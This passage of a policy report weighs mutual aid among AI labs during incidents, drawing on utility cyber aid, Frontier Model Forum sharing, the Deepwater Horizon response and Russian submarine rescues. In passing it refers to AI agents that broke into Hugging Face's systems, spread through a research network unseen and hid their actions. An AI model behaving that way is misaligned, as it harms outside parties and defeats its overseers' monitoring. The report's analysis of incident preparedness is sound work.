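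The workshop also showed how hard it is to specify what to borrow. Participants named 52 different skills. Thirty matched an existing national list of cybersecurity jobs, and ten were particular to the equipment that runs a power grid. The other twelve included leading a mixed team, coordinating its work, dealing with the press and accurately recording who did what. Monken and colleagues thought these twelve were most useful for showing companies which gaps to fill themselves before a crisis. Similarly, a lab could borrow someone to read its logs, but it would be unwise to rely on a rival to supply the person who runs its response.

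Participants recommended a pool of experts whom a group of utilities could call on, and a playbook with a standard briefing for outside helpers. The programme began with such a pool and also settled confidentiality, repayment and whom to call. Limiting helpers to advice avoids some of the harder problems, because they are less likely to break anything and have less reason to take command, but it also limits what they can do for a utility whose own staff are exhausted.

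### How labs differ from utilities

Most American utilities deliver electricity in separate territories. If hackers disable the computers of a utility in Ohio, a neighbouring utility in Pennsylvania cannot take over its customers. The neighbour loses some staff time by helping but gives up no business, and it may need the same help later.

Labs sell similar products to the same customers, who can often switch by changing a few lines of code. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) described the rivalry between those two companies as intense enough to have hastened the AI boom. A long failure at one would give the other a chance to win its customers.

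Some labs also distrust each other. In August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX, a competitor in AI, that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a programming tool that SpaceX had bought. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of use, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. This relationship is unusually bitter, and SpaceX does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum. But mutual aid depends on signed promises about what helpers will do with what they learn, and a lab that does not trust a rival with access to a product is unlikely to let that rival's engineers examine the systems behind it.

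A confidentiality agreement also protects a lab less well than a utility. A visiting engineer has little commercial use for another utility's network diagram, but a lab's training methods could save a competitor months of work. The exception for protecting one's own systems is sensible but would be hard to enforce. For example, an engineer might learn how a rival's model hid its actions and use this to make her own lab's model easier to monitor. That is a legitimate safety improvement, but she may also have learned something about training better models.

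Utilities run similar equipment, so a visiting expert can be useful quickly, but this similarity can also discourage utilities from sending help. A critic argued in Control Global's *Cyber Mutual Aid for Electric Utilities* that others may be willing to send people after an attack on one utility, but if a second attack hit another region the next day, every utility with the same equipment would keep its experts at home. The critic was writing about the control systems that run physical equipment, where attackers can exploit the same weakness many times. Batz's slides add that a cyber emergency, unlike a storm, usually comes without notice, has no clear beginning or end and is not confined to one area, so each potential helper asks, "Am I next?"

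Labs run different models, and a failure in one may not appear in another. A rival lab might therefore have more staff to spare than a utility would, although they would know less about the failed system. The events of July 2026 suggest that this advantage is small. If OpenAI had asked Anthropic for engineers in the week after its disclosure, many of the best-qualified people would have been busy checking Anthropic's own hacking tests for similar behaviour.

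The comparison works better for help that doesn't require bringing outsiders into the lab. A rival could block an account that was attacking both labs or lend spare computing power. It could also give the requester's security team a version of its model without the filters that had obstructed Hugging Face. The requester would still reveal some information, such as the logs it fed into the rival's model, but the rival would see far less than if its engineers worked in the requester's office. The rival would also need to know less about how the requester's own model works.

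### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

Labs already help one another by sharing information. The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to define what they could share, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. By comparison, the utilities reached their confidentiality agreement about seven months after the exercise and the Ukrainian attack that prompted them to act.

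The agreement covers flaws in models, threats, and worrying capabilities such as helping with biological weapons or acting without supervision. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 update from the Frontier Model Forum, reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols. The Forum had used the arrangement to develop guidance on questions about biology and hacking that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. It also planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other developers of advanced models.

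According to the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, members may use the information they receive for nine purposes, all related to safety or security. For example, a member can use a rival's warning to create training data that closes a known safety gap in its own model, but not simply to build a better product. These terms are stricter than the utilities' agreement in that they list each permitted use. They need to be stricter because the Forum's members have much more to gain than utilities do from misusing one another's information.

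Nothing in the Forum's public descriptions suggests that members have agreed to send engineers, lend computing power or open their models to one another during an incident. If they had, the Forum would have had good reason to mention it in its May brief. Individual labs may still have private arrangements.

Sharing is easiest when an outsider threatens all the labs. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing ways to detect Chinese companies that copied their models, according to a marketing article about the *Frontier Model Forum* that relayed a Bloomberg report. Each would lose if the copying continued, so none had much reason to withhold a warning. Their interests are less aligned when an incident happens inside a single lab.

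### OpenAI's promise to assist a competitor

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

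It is unclear how far OpenAI still stands by this clause. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, lists new commitments without repeating it. The charter was still on OpenAI's website, clause included, on 24 June, so Euronews (2026) went further than the evidence in concluding that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. Altman also wrote that OpenAI would at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This expresses a willingness to cooperate, but it is vaguer than the charter and does not specify what would trigger cooperation.

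Even at full strength, the clause would not amount to mutual aid. It would take effect when a competitor was close to success, not when something had gone wrong. OpenAI would decide whether the other project was careful enough to deserve help, and a lab that had just lost control of a model would struggle to qualify. The clause leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but mutual aid is supposed to settle them before an emergency. It also binds only OpenAI, so OpenAI could not use it to request help from other labs.

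### When would a safer lab agree to join?

An invented example shows how competition changes the bargain. Suppose two labs are considering a mutual aid agreement. Each year, lab A has a 10% chance of needing help with an incident, and lab B, which is more careful, has a 0.5% chance. Help is worth $380 million to the lab that receives it, after subtracting the expected cost of secrets leaking to the helper. Giving help costs $20 million in staff time, computing power and delayed work.

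The table gives each lab's expected gain from the agreement, in millions of dollars a year.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Helper bears its own costs | 0.10 × 380 − 0.005 × 20 = 37.9 | 0.005 × 380 − 0.10 × 20 = −0.1 |
| Requester repays the helper's costs | 0.10 × 360 = 36.0 | 0.005 × 360 = 1.8 |

Without repayment, B expects to receive help worth $1.9 million a year and to spend $2 million a year helping A. It would lose $100,000 a year by joining, so it stays out, even though the agreement would make the two labs $37.8 million a year better off in total. With repayment, the total gain is the same, but A pays for the help it uses, so B gains $1.8 million a year and has a reason to join. Cyber Mutual Assistance has a similar repayment rule, which makes it easier for a well-defended utility to join a group with weaker members.

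The calculation so far assumes that B has no stake in whether A recovers. That is roughly true of two utilities in different states, but a rival lab might win customers and staff if A failed. By helping, B gives up its net gain from such a failure, G, and it expects to face this choice in one year out of ten. B is better off outside the agreement if 0.10 × G is more than $1.8 million, so it withdraws once G exceeds $18 million per incident. A few large business contracts could be worth that much.

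The limit equals $360 million multiplied by B's risk and divided by A's. If both labs had the same risk, B would stay until its gain from A's failure exceeded $360 million. With a risk one-twentieth of A's, B leaves once that gain exceeds $18 million. A careful lab like B may have the staff A would most like to borrow, but it is also the easiest to tempt away because it expects to need little help in return.

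Public anger at the whole industry, by contrast, gives B a reason to help A. Suppose A's failure would bring B $50 million in new business but cost B $40 million through stricter rules and lost public trust. B's net gain would then be only $10 million, and it would stay in the agreement. If the backlash cost B $70 million, A's failure would leave B $20 million worse off. B would then want to rescue A even if B never expected to need help itself, as long as A repaid B's costs.

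The aftermath of the Hugging Face attack offers weak evidence that trouble at one lab spreads to others. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that other AI companies later disclosed worrying incidents of their own. This suggests that an incident at one lab can draw attention to the rest, but it does not show that they lost more in public trust than they gained in customers. Whether a company loses more than it gains from a rival's trouble also depends on the company. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, so each would lose money directly if its partner failed. This makes them more natural emergency helpers than a lab with no such stake.

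B could join and still refuse to help. Cyber Mutual Assistance lets members decline any request, and an agreement between labs would probably have to allow this too. By the time A asks for help, its one-in-ten emergency has happened, so to help, B must give up all of G now in return for the future benefits of membership.

Suppose the agreement expels any member that refuses to help. After expulsion, B would lose $1.8 million a year in expected benefits, but would no longer have to give up G in one year out of ten. If B values a steady $1 a year at $10 today, membership is worth $18 million minus G. B therefore helps only if G is less than $18 million minus G, which means G must be below $9 million. If G is between $9 million and $18 million, B would benefit from an agreement that both labs always kept, yet it would refuse when A asked for help. If refusing carried no penalty, as in a purely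 voluntary programme, only reputation or fear of a backlash would give B a reason to keep its promise.

Labs could deal with this by paying helpers more than their costs. If A promised in advance to pay an extra $30 million, B would be willing to help whenever its net gain from A's failure was below that amount, even without the threat of expulsion. A would still gain $330 million. The labs would have to agree on the fee beforehand, because during the emergency B could demand almost the full value of the rescue. They would also need advice on competition law, since part of the fee would compensate B for customers it had not taken from A. Oil companies have avoided some of this bargaining by paying for specialist spill responders, whose business does not depend on a competitor's failure.

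## What does oil-spill response show about taking help?

The Marine Spill Response Corporation, a cleanup company based in Virginia, is one of these specialists. Claims Journal (2010) reported that by July 2010 much of the company's available equipment was already in the Gulf of Mexico, where the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had exploded on 20 April. The explosion killed eleven workers, and oil poured from BP's well for 87 days. The United States had laws, contracts and plans for getting help in such an emergency, yet it left dozens of foreign offers unanswered for weeks.

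### How the United States arranges help before a spill

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, the year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. Companies that run oil tankers, rigs and terminals must prepare response plans for the worst spill they could cause. The plans name cleanup contractors, which must keep suitable equipment ready at the industry's expense. A company therefore chooses its contractors and agrees on terms with them before a spill. Federal law also protects these contractors from liability for their response work, with exceptions.

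In coastal waters, a Coast Guard officer called the federal on-scene coordinator directs the response to an oil spill. The company that caused the spill joins the command and pays for the work, and the affected states also take part. Many people did not know this during the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010. According to the Coast Guard's official account, the *On Scene Coordinator Report Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (2011), state and local leaders were used to hurricanes, in which they lead and the federal government pays most of the bill. This confusion delayed cooperation, even though the law was clear about who was in charge.

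The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling noted that drillers must pay to remove spilled oil even if they were not careless. A federal fund can pay first and recover the money from the polluter. When the BP spill began, the fund could spend no more than $100 million on one incident, and Congress had to raise the limit. BP paid far more than $100 million, and the coordinator's team called its solvency "pivotal". A smaller driller might have run out of money while its well was still leaking.

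This system had dealt with about 1,500 spills a year since 1990, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Incident Specific Preparedness Review (ISPR)* (2011). BP's plan for the well met the government's standards, but the spill required more equipment than the contractors could supply. A national database listed nearly 4.5 million feet of boom, the floating barrier that holds back oil, with about a million feet of it in the Gulf states. After officials revised their local plans during the spill, they needed about five million feet. BP bought up the large stockpiles and ordered more from factories in the United States and China.

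The Coast Guard's reviewers also found that its preparations had weakened over the previous decade, partly because prevention had worked. There had been fewer large spills, so fewer officers had experience of one, and some local plans still had sections marked "To Be Developed". A lab's preparations could weaken in the same way if it went several years without a serious incident.

### A rescue company owned by rivals

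Shell and ExxonMobil joined the discussions about how to stop BP's well. On 21 July 2010, six days after BP capped it, they and two other competitors, Chevron and ConocoPhillips, announced a $1 billion system for containing the next deepwater blowout. According to ConocoPhillips' *New Oil Spill Containment System to Protect Gulf of Mexico* (2010), the system would start mobilising within 24 hours, work at depths of up to 10,000 feet and contain 100,000 barrels of oil a day. That planned capacity was well above the flow from BP's well, which released about five million barrels in 87 days, or roughly 57,000 a day.

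The founders created a nonprofit, the Marine Well Containment Company, to own and maintain the equipment. Slides by its chief executive, Massey (2011), show that an interim system was ready by 17 February 2011 and that the company soon had ten members, including BP, each with an equal share and vote. In testimony to the House Natural Resources Committee, the company described its capping stack, a device that seals a blown-out well, as one of the most critical parts of the system.

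MWCC's ten members had operated about 70% of the deepwater wells drilled in the US Gulf from 2007 to 2009, according to Maritime Professional's *MWCC Membership Grows* (2011). Other companies can pay to use MWCC's equipment for a particular well. A second group, HWCG, relies more on mutual aid. HWCG's *Response Approach* describes an annual drill in which a host company and its mutual-aid supporters plan the response to an imagined blowout in detail.

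The founders had a strong commercial reason to cooperate. ExxonMobil's *The energy industry's joint safety venture, Marine Well Containment Company (MWCC)* explains that the company worked with regulators so that the system would allow the government to issue new drilling permits. Each founder needed permits, and sharing one system was cheaper than building four.

Like the cleanup contractors, a jointly owned company gains no customers when a member's well fails, and the members have already paid for the equipment. Regular tests and drills are good evidence that the company is ready, but weaker evidence that it would succeed in a real blowout. Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman, called the founders' plan a "positive step" but urged them to spend more on preventing blowouts.

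### What countries have agreed about requests and repayment

The *International Convention on Oil Pollution Preparedness, Response and Co-operation (OPRC)* (1990) sets rules for how countries help one another with oil spills. By May 2016, 109 states had ratified it, including the United States. Each country must name an authority that can request help on its behalf or decide whether to give it (text published by Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, 2001). Each country must also tell the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, what equipment and expertise it could make available.

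Member countries agree that when a spill is serious enough, they will provide what advice, technical support and equipment they can spare to any affected member that asks. The country asking for help must take legal or administrative steps to let ships, aircraft, people and equipment enter, work and leave quickly.

The requester repays the helper unless they have agreed otherwise, according to a summary by IAPH, the international ports association. The helper calculates its costs fairly under its own law and usual practice. If the requester cannot recover the full amount through a compensation claim, it may ask the helper to reduce the bill, waive the rest or wait for payment.

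These rules are sensible for a country that knows what it needs and asks for it. But the convention has no procedure for a country that receives dozens of unrequested offers, as the United States did in 2010.

### Who offered help after Deepwater Horizon?

| Date in 2010 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early May | BP buys boom and two skimmers, which collect oil from the water's surface, from Mexico. Norway supplies eight skimming systems. |
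| 5 May | The State Department reports 13 foreign offers and promises decisions within a day or two. |
| 19 May | The State Department sees no reason yet to accept any of them. |
| 14 June | The count reaches 17 countries and four international bodies. |
| 16 June | The federal coordinator finds that the United States has too few specialised skimming ships. |
| 23 June | 25 countries and four bodies have offered help. Officials have accepted six offers, declined one and left 50 under consideration. |
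| 29 June | The United States announces that it will accept 22 offers from 12 countries and bodies. |
| 15 July | BP caps the well. |

The May announcements come from Kaniewski and Carafano's *Flooded with Help* (2010). The 14 June count comes from CNN's *State Dept. says 17 Nations have offered help in oil disaster* (2010), and the 23 June count from Goldman's FactCheck.org article, *Oil Spill, Foreign Help and the Jones Act* (2010). The blog still4hill (2010) reposted the State Department's 29 June announcement.

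More foreign help had arrived than the official acceptances show. By 29 June, 24 foreign vessels were already working in the region and nine countries had provided equipment or other assistance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. accepting international help with gulf oil spill, State Department says*. Boom from Mexico, Norway and Brazil began arriving as early as 11 May. BP could buy foreign equipment as an ordinary customer while diplomats were still considering a government's offer.

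A later tally, by contrast, probably overstates how much help the United States accepted. Fox News' *100 Days of Oil* reported that the country had accepted 31 offers from 27 countries and four international bodies. But 31 is also the total number of those countries and bodies, so it probably counts all those that had offered help, whether or not the United States had accepted it.

Most of the offers of help had to be paid for. ProPublica found that only Mexico had offered anything free, which was some boom. The Hartford Business Journal reported that at the end of June almost all the countries and groups still expected payment, except Mexico for the boom and two international bodies for technical coordination. A Coast Guard spokesman said the offers were normally "offers to sell resources to BP or the U.S. government".

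So Washington was not rejecting gifts, but that doesn't excuse a slow answer. Under the 1990 convention, requesters are expected to pay, and BP would have paid here. Kaniewski and Carafano pointed out that Sweden had itself paid Germany and the Czech Republic for emergency power units after a storm. Officials could reasonably compare foreign and American prices, but they didn't need several weeks to do it.

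Sorting the offers was the bigger problem. Hundreds reached the government by different routes, including the State Department, members of Congress, the spill commanders and BP. Some lacked basic information, so officials had to write back several times. The coordinator's team admitted that at first nobody had a system for recording offers, checking them and matching them to needs, so some governments received contradictory replies. Responders bought and used foreign fire-resistant boom before the formal acceptance process existed, and officials were then unsure what was still available.

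The command also received more than 3,900 ideas for stopping the leak or cleaning up the oil. The owners of the *A Whale*, a 1,100-foot cargo ship, converted it into a skimmer and hired a publicist to promote it. Government engineers spent time watching its trials, and it did not work. A command that cannot sort offers quickly will lose the useful ones among the bad ones.

### Did the Jones Act keep foreign ships away?

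Critics blamed the Jones Act, a 1920 law that reserves the carriage of goods between American ports for ships built, owned and crewed by Americans. Sarah Palin, the former governor of Alaska, wanted President Obama to suspend the law so that foreign skimmers could help, as President Bush had done after Hurricane Katrina. A 2012 law review note, *The Jones Act*, cites a Wall Street Journal article claiming that crews had to fit Dutch skimming equipment to American ships to get around the law.

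The law did not apply to most of the offshore cleanup, because it reached only three nautical miles from the coast and the well was more than 40 miles out. A foreign ship could skim oil beyond the limit and unload it in an American port. Closer to shore, foreign spill-response ships could work if the coordinator found too few suitable American ships and the foreign ships' home countries would admit American ships in return. The Secretary of Homeland Security could also waive the law in some cases.

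By mid-June, 15 foreign ships were taking part in the response without a Jones Act waiver. The coordinator later used the exemption to admit three classes of French-made vessels and a Canadian ship. Seven foreign ships at the well received waivers, mainly so they could bring oil closer to shore if a storm forced them to leave. Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Response's *Jones Act Fact Sheet* (2010) states that officials had not declined any offer because of the law.

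A denial from the agencies being criticized is weak evidence, and the fact-checkers at FactCheck.org and ProPublica relied heavily on official statements. The National Commission's findings are stronger evidence because its staff conducted their own interviews, although Obama had appointed the Commission. The law review note quotes its finding that officials turned down some foreign equipment for operational reasons. Dutch vessels would have taken weeks to fit out and sail, and a Taiwanese "super-skimmer", probably the *A Whale*, was expensive and very inefficient in the Gulf. *Presidential Commission Report on DEEPWATER HORIZON Exonerates Jones Act* (Papavizas, 2011) notes the Commission's further conclusion that the national commander "appears to have granted waivers and exemptions when requested".

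The popular claim is therefore wrong, but the Jones Act may have had smaller effects. Foreign skimmers could not use the exemption near the shore until the coordinator declared a shortage on 16 June, eight weeks after the explosion. Officials also had to find out whether a government or a private company owned the equipment being offered, partly so they could buy it without breaking the law. The coordinator's team said the Act never impeded operations, but acknowledged that confusion over ownership caused some delay.

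### The delay that remains

Sweden had three new coast guard ships built for large oil spills, each able to collect nearly 50 tons of oil an hour and store 1,000 tons. According to Kaniewski and Carafano, the State Department asked for details on 7 May, and Sweden replied the same day that boom could leave within days and ships in a couple of weeks. In late June the department still listed the offer as "under consideration".

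Both men had reasons to be critical. Kaniewski had helped write the Bush administration's report on its failures after Katrina, and Carafano worked for the conservative Heritage Foundation. Their figures may also overstate how much oil the ships could have collected, because the oil lay in scattered streaks and a skimmer works at full capacity only in thick oil. But their main complaint holds up well, because forty days after Sweden replied, the coordinator formally declared that the United States had too few ships of this general kind.

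The Commission's explanation of why officials refused the Dutch vessels has a similar weakness. A ship that needs several weeks to arrive is useless in a short emergency, but this emergency lasted 87 days. If officials had accepted such a ship in early May, it could probably have worked for a month or more before BP capped the well. They did not know then how long the oil would flow, so refusing was reasonable only if they were confident of stopping it soon.

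Officials may also have underestimated the spill. BP estimated that seven million gallons, or about 170,000 barrels, had escaped by 25 May. If the well leaked at a steady rate, the later total implies that about two million barrels had escaped by then, twelve times as much. Anyone who believed BP's figure would have thought American equipment was enough. OpenAI made a comparable mistake in July 2026, when its staff restarted the tests because they believed they had fixed the problem.

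BP's role may have slowed the decision further. On 19 May a State Department spokesman said the government would let BP decide what expertise it needed. BP knew its well best, but it was also paying for the help and had a reason to think the spill was small. The Coast Guard's reviewers found no evidence that the Coast Guard and BP colluded, so it seems more likely that the government trusted BP too much.

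Different parts of the US government also took different positions. *International aspects*, by the French spill-response centre Cedre, reports that the United States first declined offers and then began seeking boom abroad in early May, fire-resistant boom in early June and large skimmers in mid-June. If so, American officials were looking for foreign boom at about the time the State Department saw no reason to accept any offers.

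The coordinator's team had a fair defence of how it handled foreign offers of boom, since many were of the wrong type or quantity and the public wrongly believed there was a shortage on the water, but this defence does not apply to skimmers. The lack of a system for handling offers explains some of the delay, although after Katrina the government had written procedures for foreign help, and Kaniewski and Carafano could not tell whether anyone was using them. None of this explains why the coordinator declared the shortage of skimmers in mid-June rather than several weeks earlier.

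Officials declined only one offer, a French chemical for dispersing oil that the United States had not approved. They kept most of the others open in case they needed them later. This was convenient for the command, but a helper with a crew on standby could not easily tell whether its offer might still be accepted.

### How much of this would work for AI?

A lab could copy the oil-spill response plans by naming a forensic contractor and an independent evaluator, signing terms with both, and having someone outside the company check that they could handle a very bad incident. The check would have to cover the whole industry, because every lab's plan might name the same contractor and several labs might need it in the same week. The coordinator's team recommended something similar for oil spills, an inventory of trained people and equipment actually ready to deploy.

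The polluter's duty to pay would also work well for AI incidents, especially with a fund that pays first. After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face didn't learn that the agents were OpenAI's until a week after shutting them out. A fund could have hired help for Hugging Face immediately and billed OpenAI later. Payments need a limit, however. BP paid local boat owners so much to help with the cleanup that some had little reason to return to fishing when the work ran out.

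A jointly owned rescue company is harder for AI labs to copy. Deepwater wells are similar enough for one capping stack to fit many of them, but labs build their own internal systems, and no single device could shut them all down. A shared company could still keep clean computers, a capable model without cyber filters and a team of engineers whom every member lab had vetted in advance. But American labs do not need a permit to train a model, so they lack the incentive that brought the oil companies together. AI incidents also have no equivalent of the federal coordinator, who has authority over an oil spill without needing the polluter's consent.

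The largest difference between an oil spill and an AI incident is how much confidential information a helper needs. Sweden could describe its ships' capacity in a single message, and their crews would have learned almost nothing about BP's business by skimming its oil. An AI expert is useful only with access to private logs, staff and perhaps the model itself, as the METR and Redwood researchers found at OpenAI. A lab can't judge from a list of skills how much the expert will help, and it has to reveal secrets to find out.

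Everyone could see the oil, so foreign governments offered help without waiting for a request. Outsiders could not see the agents moving through OpenAI's research network, and even OpenAI missed them for days. A lab in that position would have fewer officials to consult than the US government had in 2010, but it would receive no offers of help until it told somebody.

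## Why is help refused or accepted too late?

Nobody offers help to a lab that hides its emergency. Even after disclosing the emergency, a lab may refuse help, and outsiders usually can't tell why. Suppose a rival offers engineers and the lab answers that it has the situation under control. The lab may be protecting secrets that the engineers would see, or protecting its reputation, since accepting would confirm that something had gone badly wrong. It may sincerely believe its answer because it doesn't realize how bad things are. Or it may have nobody on duty who can accept the offer, check who the engineers are and give them work.

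These causes need different remedies. A lab worried about secrets might accept a helper who agrees to limited access, and a lab worried about its reputation might accept one who promises confidentiality. Neither promise would persuade a lab that thinks it has already solved the problem. That lab needs evidence that the problem remains. A lab with no way to receive help would have had to prepare months earlier.

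### Why Russia waited to accept help for the Kursk

The nuclear submarine *Kursk* sank in the Barents Sea during a naval exercise on 12 August 2000, after two explosions at about 11.30 am Moscow time. Of the 118 men aboard, 23 survived the explosions and gathered in the ninth compartment, at the stern, which had a rescue hatch. According to *The Kursk Accident* (Amundsen, Lind and colleagues, 2001), a report for Norway's radiation protection authority, a Russian rescue ship found the wreck early the next morning, 116 metres down.

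Over the following days the navy repeatedly tried and failed to attach its own rescue vehicles to the hatch. Norway, Britain and the United States offered help, but Russia did not want it at first. Russia formally asked Britain for help on 16 August and Norway on 17 August, according to a day-by-day account by Chuen, Moltz and Sokov (2000), also called *The Kursk Accident*. Amundsen and colleagues say President Putin decided to accept foreign help on 17 August, but a Russian aircraft had carried the British rescue equipment to Norway the day before.

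Russia had secrets to protect. It let the Norwegian ship's underwater robot inspect only the stern, from the propellers to the reactor compartment. The divers protested, but the limit probably did little harm to the rescue, because any survivors would have been in the stern. When a second foreign ship came in October to recover bodies, foreign divers helped to cut holes in the hull, but only Russian divers went inside. Russia could therefore accept help and still protect its secrets. Although secrecy explains the navy's reluctance, it doesn't explain why the navy took four days to ask for help on terms like these.

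The evidence that the navy was protecting its reputation is less direct. Officials blamed the failed rescue attempts on bad weather, a damaged hatch and a hull leaning at 60 degrees. Investigators later found that the hull leaned by only about 1.5 degrees, and according to Norwegian reports, the hatch was not too damaged for the British rescue vehicle. Officers might have made these claims to save face, but they might also have believed them after misreading poor video in a storm.

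Some of the people in charge probably misjudged the situation. According to Chuen and colleagues, the authorities said on 16 August that the crew had enough oxygen until 25 August. Anyone who believed this would have thought there was time for Russian crews to try again. Igor Kurdin, a submarine captain who chaired a submariners' club in St Petersburg, told the broadcaster RFE/RL ten years later that if Putin's subordinates had assured him they needed no help, they had deceived him.

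Russia also had no good way to receive help. Kurdin recalled that the British naval attaché had telephoned to offer help and complained that "no one wants to talk to us". Officials met the attaché only after someone from Kurdin's group had appeared on live television. A Russian delegation then flew to Brussels to compare the size of the submarine's hatch with the fitting on the British rescue vehicle, which the two navies could have done years earlier.

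### Could faster acceptance have saved the survivors?

Earlier outside help probably could not have saved the 23 men who survived the explosions aboard the Russian submarine Kursk. Russia's prosecutor general, Vladimir Ustinov, announced in July 2002 that they had died of carbon monoxide poisoning within eight hours, according to Interfax's *Kursk submarine investigation officially closed (Part 2)*. That would be by about 7.30 pm on 12 August 2000, before the navy had found the submarine.

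This conclusion suited the government because it made the delay irrelevant. A senior admiral, Vladislav Ilyin, had publicly disagreed with prosecutors four months earlier. He thought the last sailors in the ninth compartment died on the third day, according to AccessWDUN's *Russian admiral says 23 Kursk sailors could have remained alive after disaster* (2002). Ilyin's view deserves some weight because it made his own navy look worse. But the notes that divers later found support the prosecutors, because the sailors wrote none of them more than about six hours after the sinking.

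Even if Ilyin's estimate is right and the last men died on 14 or 15 August, there was too little time for the Norwegian divers to reach them. The divers' ship left Tromsø at about 1 pm on 18 August and took 31 hours to arrive. They opened the inner hatch on the morning of 21 August, almost three days after setting out, and found the compartment flooded. If the ship had sailed as soon as the navy found the wreck, early on 13 August, and the divers had worked at the same pace, they would have opened the hatch on 16 August.

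Nobody making the decision knew any of this. The navy believed some of the crew might be alive and said they had oxygen for days, and the delay was indefensible given those beliefs. A lab will also have to decide whether to call for help before it knows whether help can still make a difference.

### The rescue of the AS-28

On 4 August 2005 a small Russian submarine, the AS-28, became stuck 190 metres down off the Kamchatka Peninsula with seven men aboard. HISTORY.com's *Trapped Russian sub rescued* (2010) puts the start of the emergency at 1 pm. According to a Russian newspaper report relayed by Rediff (2005), the news came out only when a submariner's wife called a radio station the next morning, nearly 24 hours after the distress signal. Later that day Russia asked Britain, Japan and the United States for help.

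| | *Kursk* | AS-28 |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | 12 August 2000, about 11.30 am | 4 August 2005, about 1 pm |
| Request for help | 16 August (Britain) and 17 August (Norway) | 5 August |
| Foreign team reaches the submarine | 19 August, about 8 pm | 7 August |
| Outcome | Divers find no survivors on 21 August | All seven men surface alive on 7 August |

Accounts differ on how willing the navy was. The Russian newspaper *Gazeta* accused it of trying to cover up the accident, as it had with the *Kursk*. But Powis and Riches, Royal Navy officers who worked on submarine rescue, wrote that Russia called for help almost as soon as it knew it could not free the vessel. Riches had led the British team.

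*Inside the British Operation*, by the journalist Frank Pope, contains evidence of both. Staff at the local naval headquarters tell the wife of the submarine's pilot that there is no problem. But when the British naval attaché tells the defence ministry that a team could arrive within 36 hours, a vice-admiral calls back immediately to accept and asks whether it could come faster. The navy seems to have hidden the accident for a day while it tried to manage alone, and then accepted help without haggling, which was the only part the British officers saw.

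That lost day could have killed the crew. A British robot called Scorpio took five or six hours to cut the submarine free, and by then the men had been underwater for almost 76 hours. Riches thought they had 10 to 12 hours of oxygen left, according to *Russian leaders praise Royal Navy as seven survive mini-sub drama* (Osborn, 2005), though The Christian Science Monitor's *Cooperation results in sub rescue* gave the figure as about a day. All seven would have died if Russia had waited four days to ask for help, as it did in 2000.

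### Why Russia asked sooner in 2005

Russia asked for help within about a day, even though it still had a strong interest in secrecy. The cables that trapped the AS-28 belonged to a secret network of underwater microphones for detecting enemy submarines, and the British robot carried cameras. A Russian launch towed the freed submarine out of the British team's sight before anyone opened its hatch.

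Russia had become much better able to receive help. It had joined a NATO-led working group on submarine rescue, which in 2004 set up a liaison office, ISMERLO, to pass on requests and offers. NATO (2005) reported that, as a result, the British team already had the AS-28's specifications and Russia knew that Britain had suitable equipment. The US Navy was in touch with Russian officers both directly and through the office, according to a statement carried by DVIDS, the US military's media service.

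The people involved also knew one another. In June 2005 rescuers from 14 countries had practised together in the Mediterranean, and Russian officers had directed one exercise with a Turkish submarine. The British attaché in Moscow was a submarine engineer who understood the rescue equipment and Royal Navy policy. His predecessor in 2000 had struggled to find anyone who would speak to him.

After the public anger over the *Kursk* in 2000, refusing help a second time would probably have embarrassed Russia's navy more than accepting it. A commentator told The Christian Science Monitor that this time commanders "didn't put secrecy first".

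We can't tell from two accidents which change mattered most. The navy also knew in 2005 that the crew were alive and running out of air. In 2000 it had only unconfirmed reports of tapping on the hull. A commander who knows seven named men have perhaps two days of air will find it easier to ask for help than one who fears everyone is already dead. The closest equivalent for a lab would be firm evidence that its model was still attacking someone.

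### Help that cannot start work

A requester can want help and still fail to get it because the request never reaches the helper. On 7 April 1989 a fire broke out on the Soviet submarine *Komsomolets* in the Norwegian Sea. The head of the Soviet navy put aside any concern about secrecy or prestige and ordered his headquarters to take every step to save the crew, including getting assistance from Norway. But nobody alerted the Norwegians, according to the CIA's *The Komsomolets Disaster*. They knew about the Soviet alert from intercepted messages, but delayed sending help because they could not tell whether it was only a rescue exercise.

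Even in 2005, the British team lost time after landing in Kamchatka. Air force officials asked for a detailed inventory of the equipment for customs. Russia had promised machinery to unload the aircraft, but none at the airfield could lift the largest item. Powis and Riches explain that Russian cargo aircraft carry their own unloading gear, so the Russians had expected the British aircraft to carry it too. The US Navy arrived a few hours later with machinery from a base in Japan, which solved the problem. The team's ship sailed ten hours after the British had landed.

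When Hurricane Katrina hit the US Gulf coast later that month, the US government made the opposite mistake by accepting help before it knew how to use it. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2006 that officials had improvised their procedures because the country had never received so much foreign disaster aid. They accepted food and medical supplies that were unsuitable for the United States and paid about $80,000 to store them. Some donations from foreign militaries arrived without oversight from the coordinating agencies. Foreign donors also gave $126 million in cash, and nearly half of it was still in a Treasury account months later.

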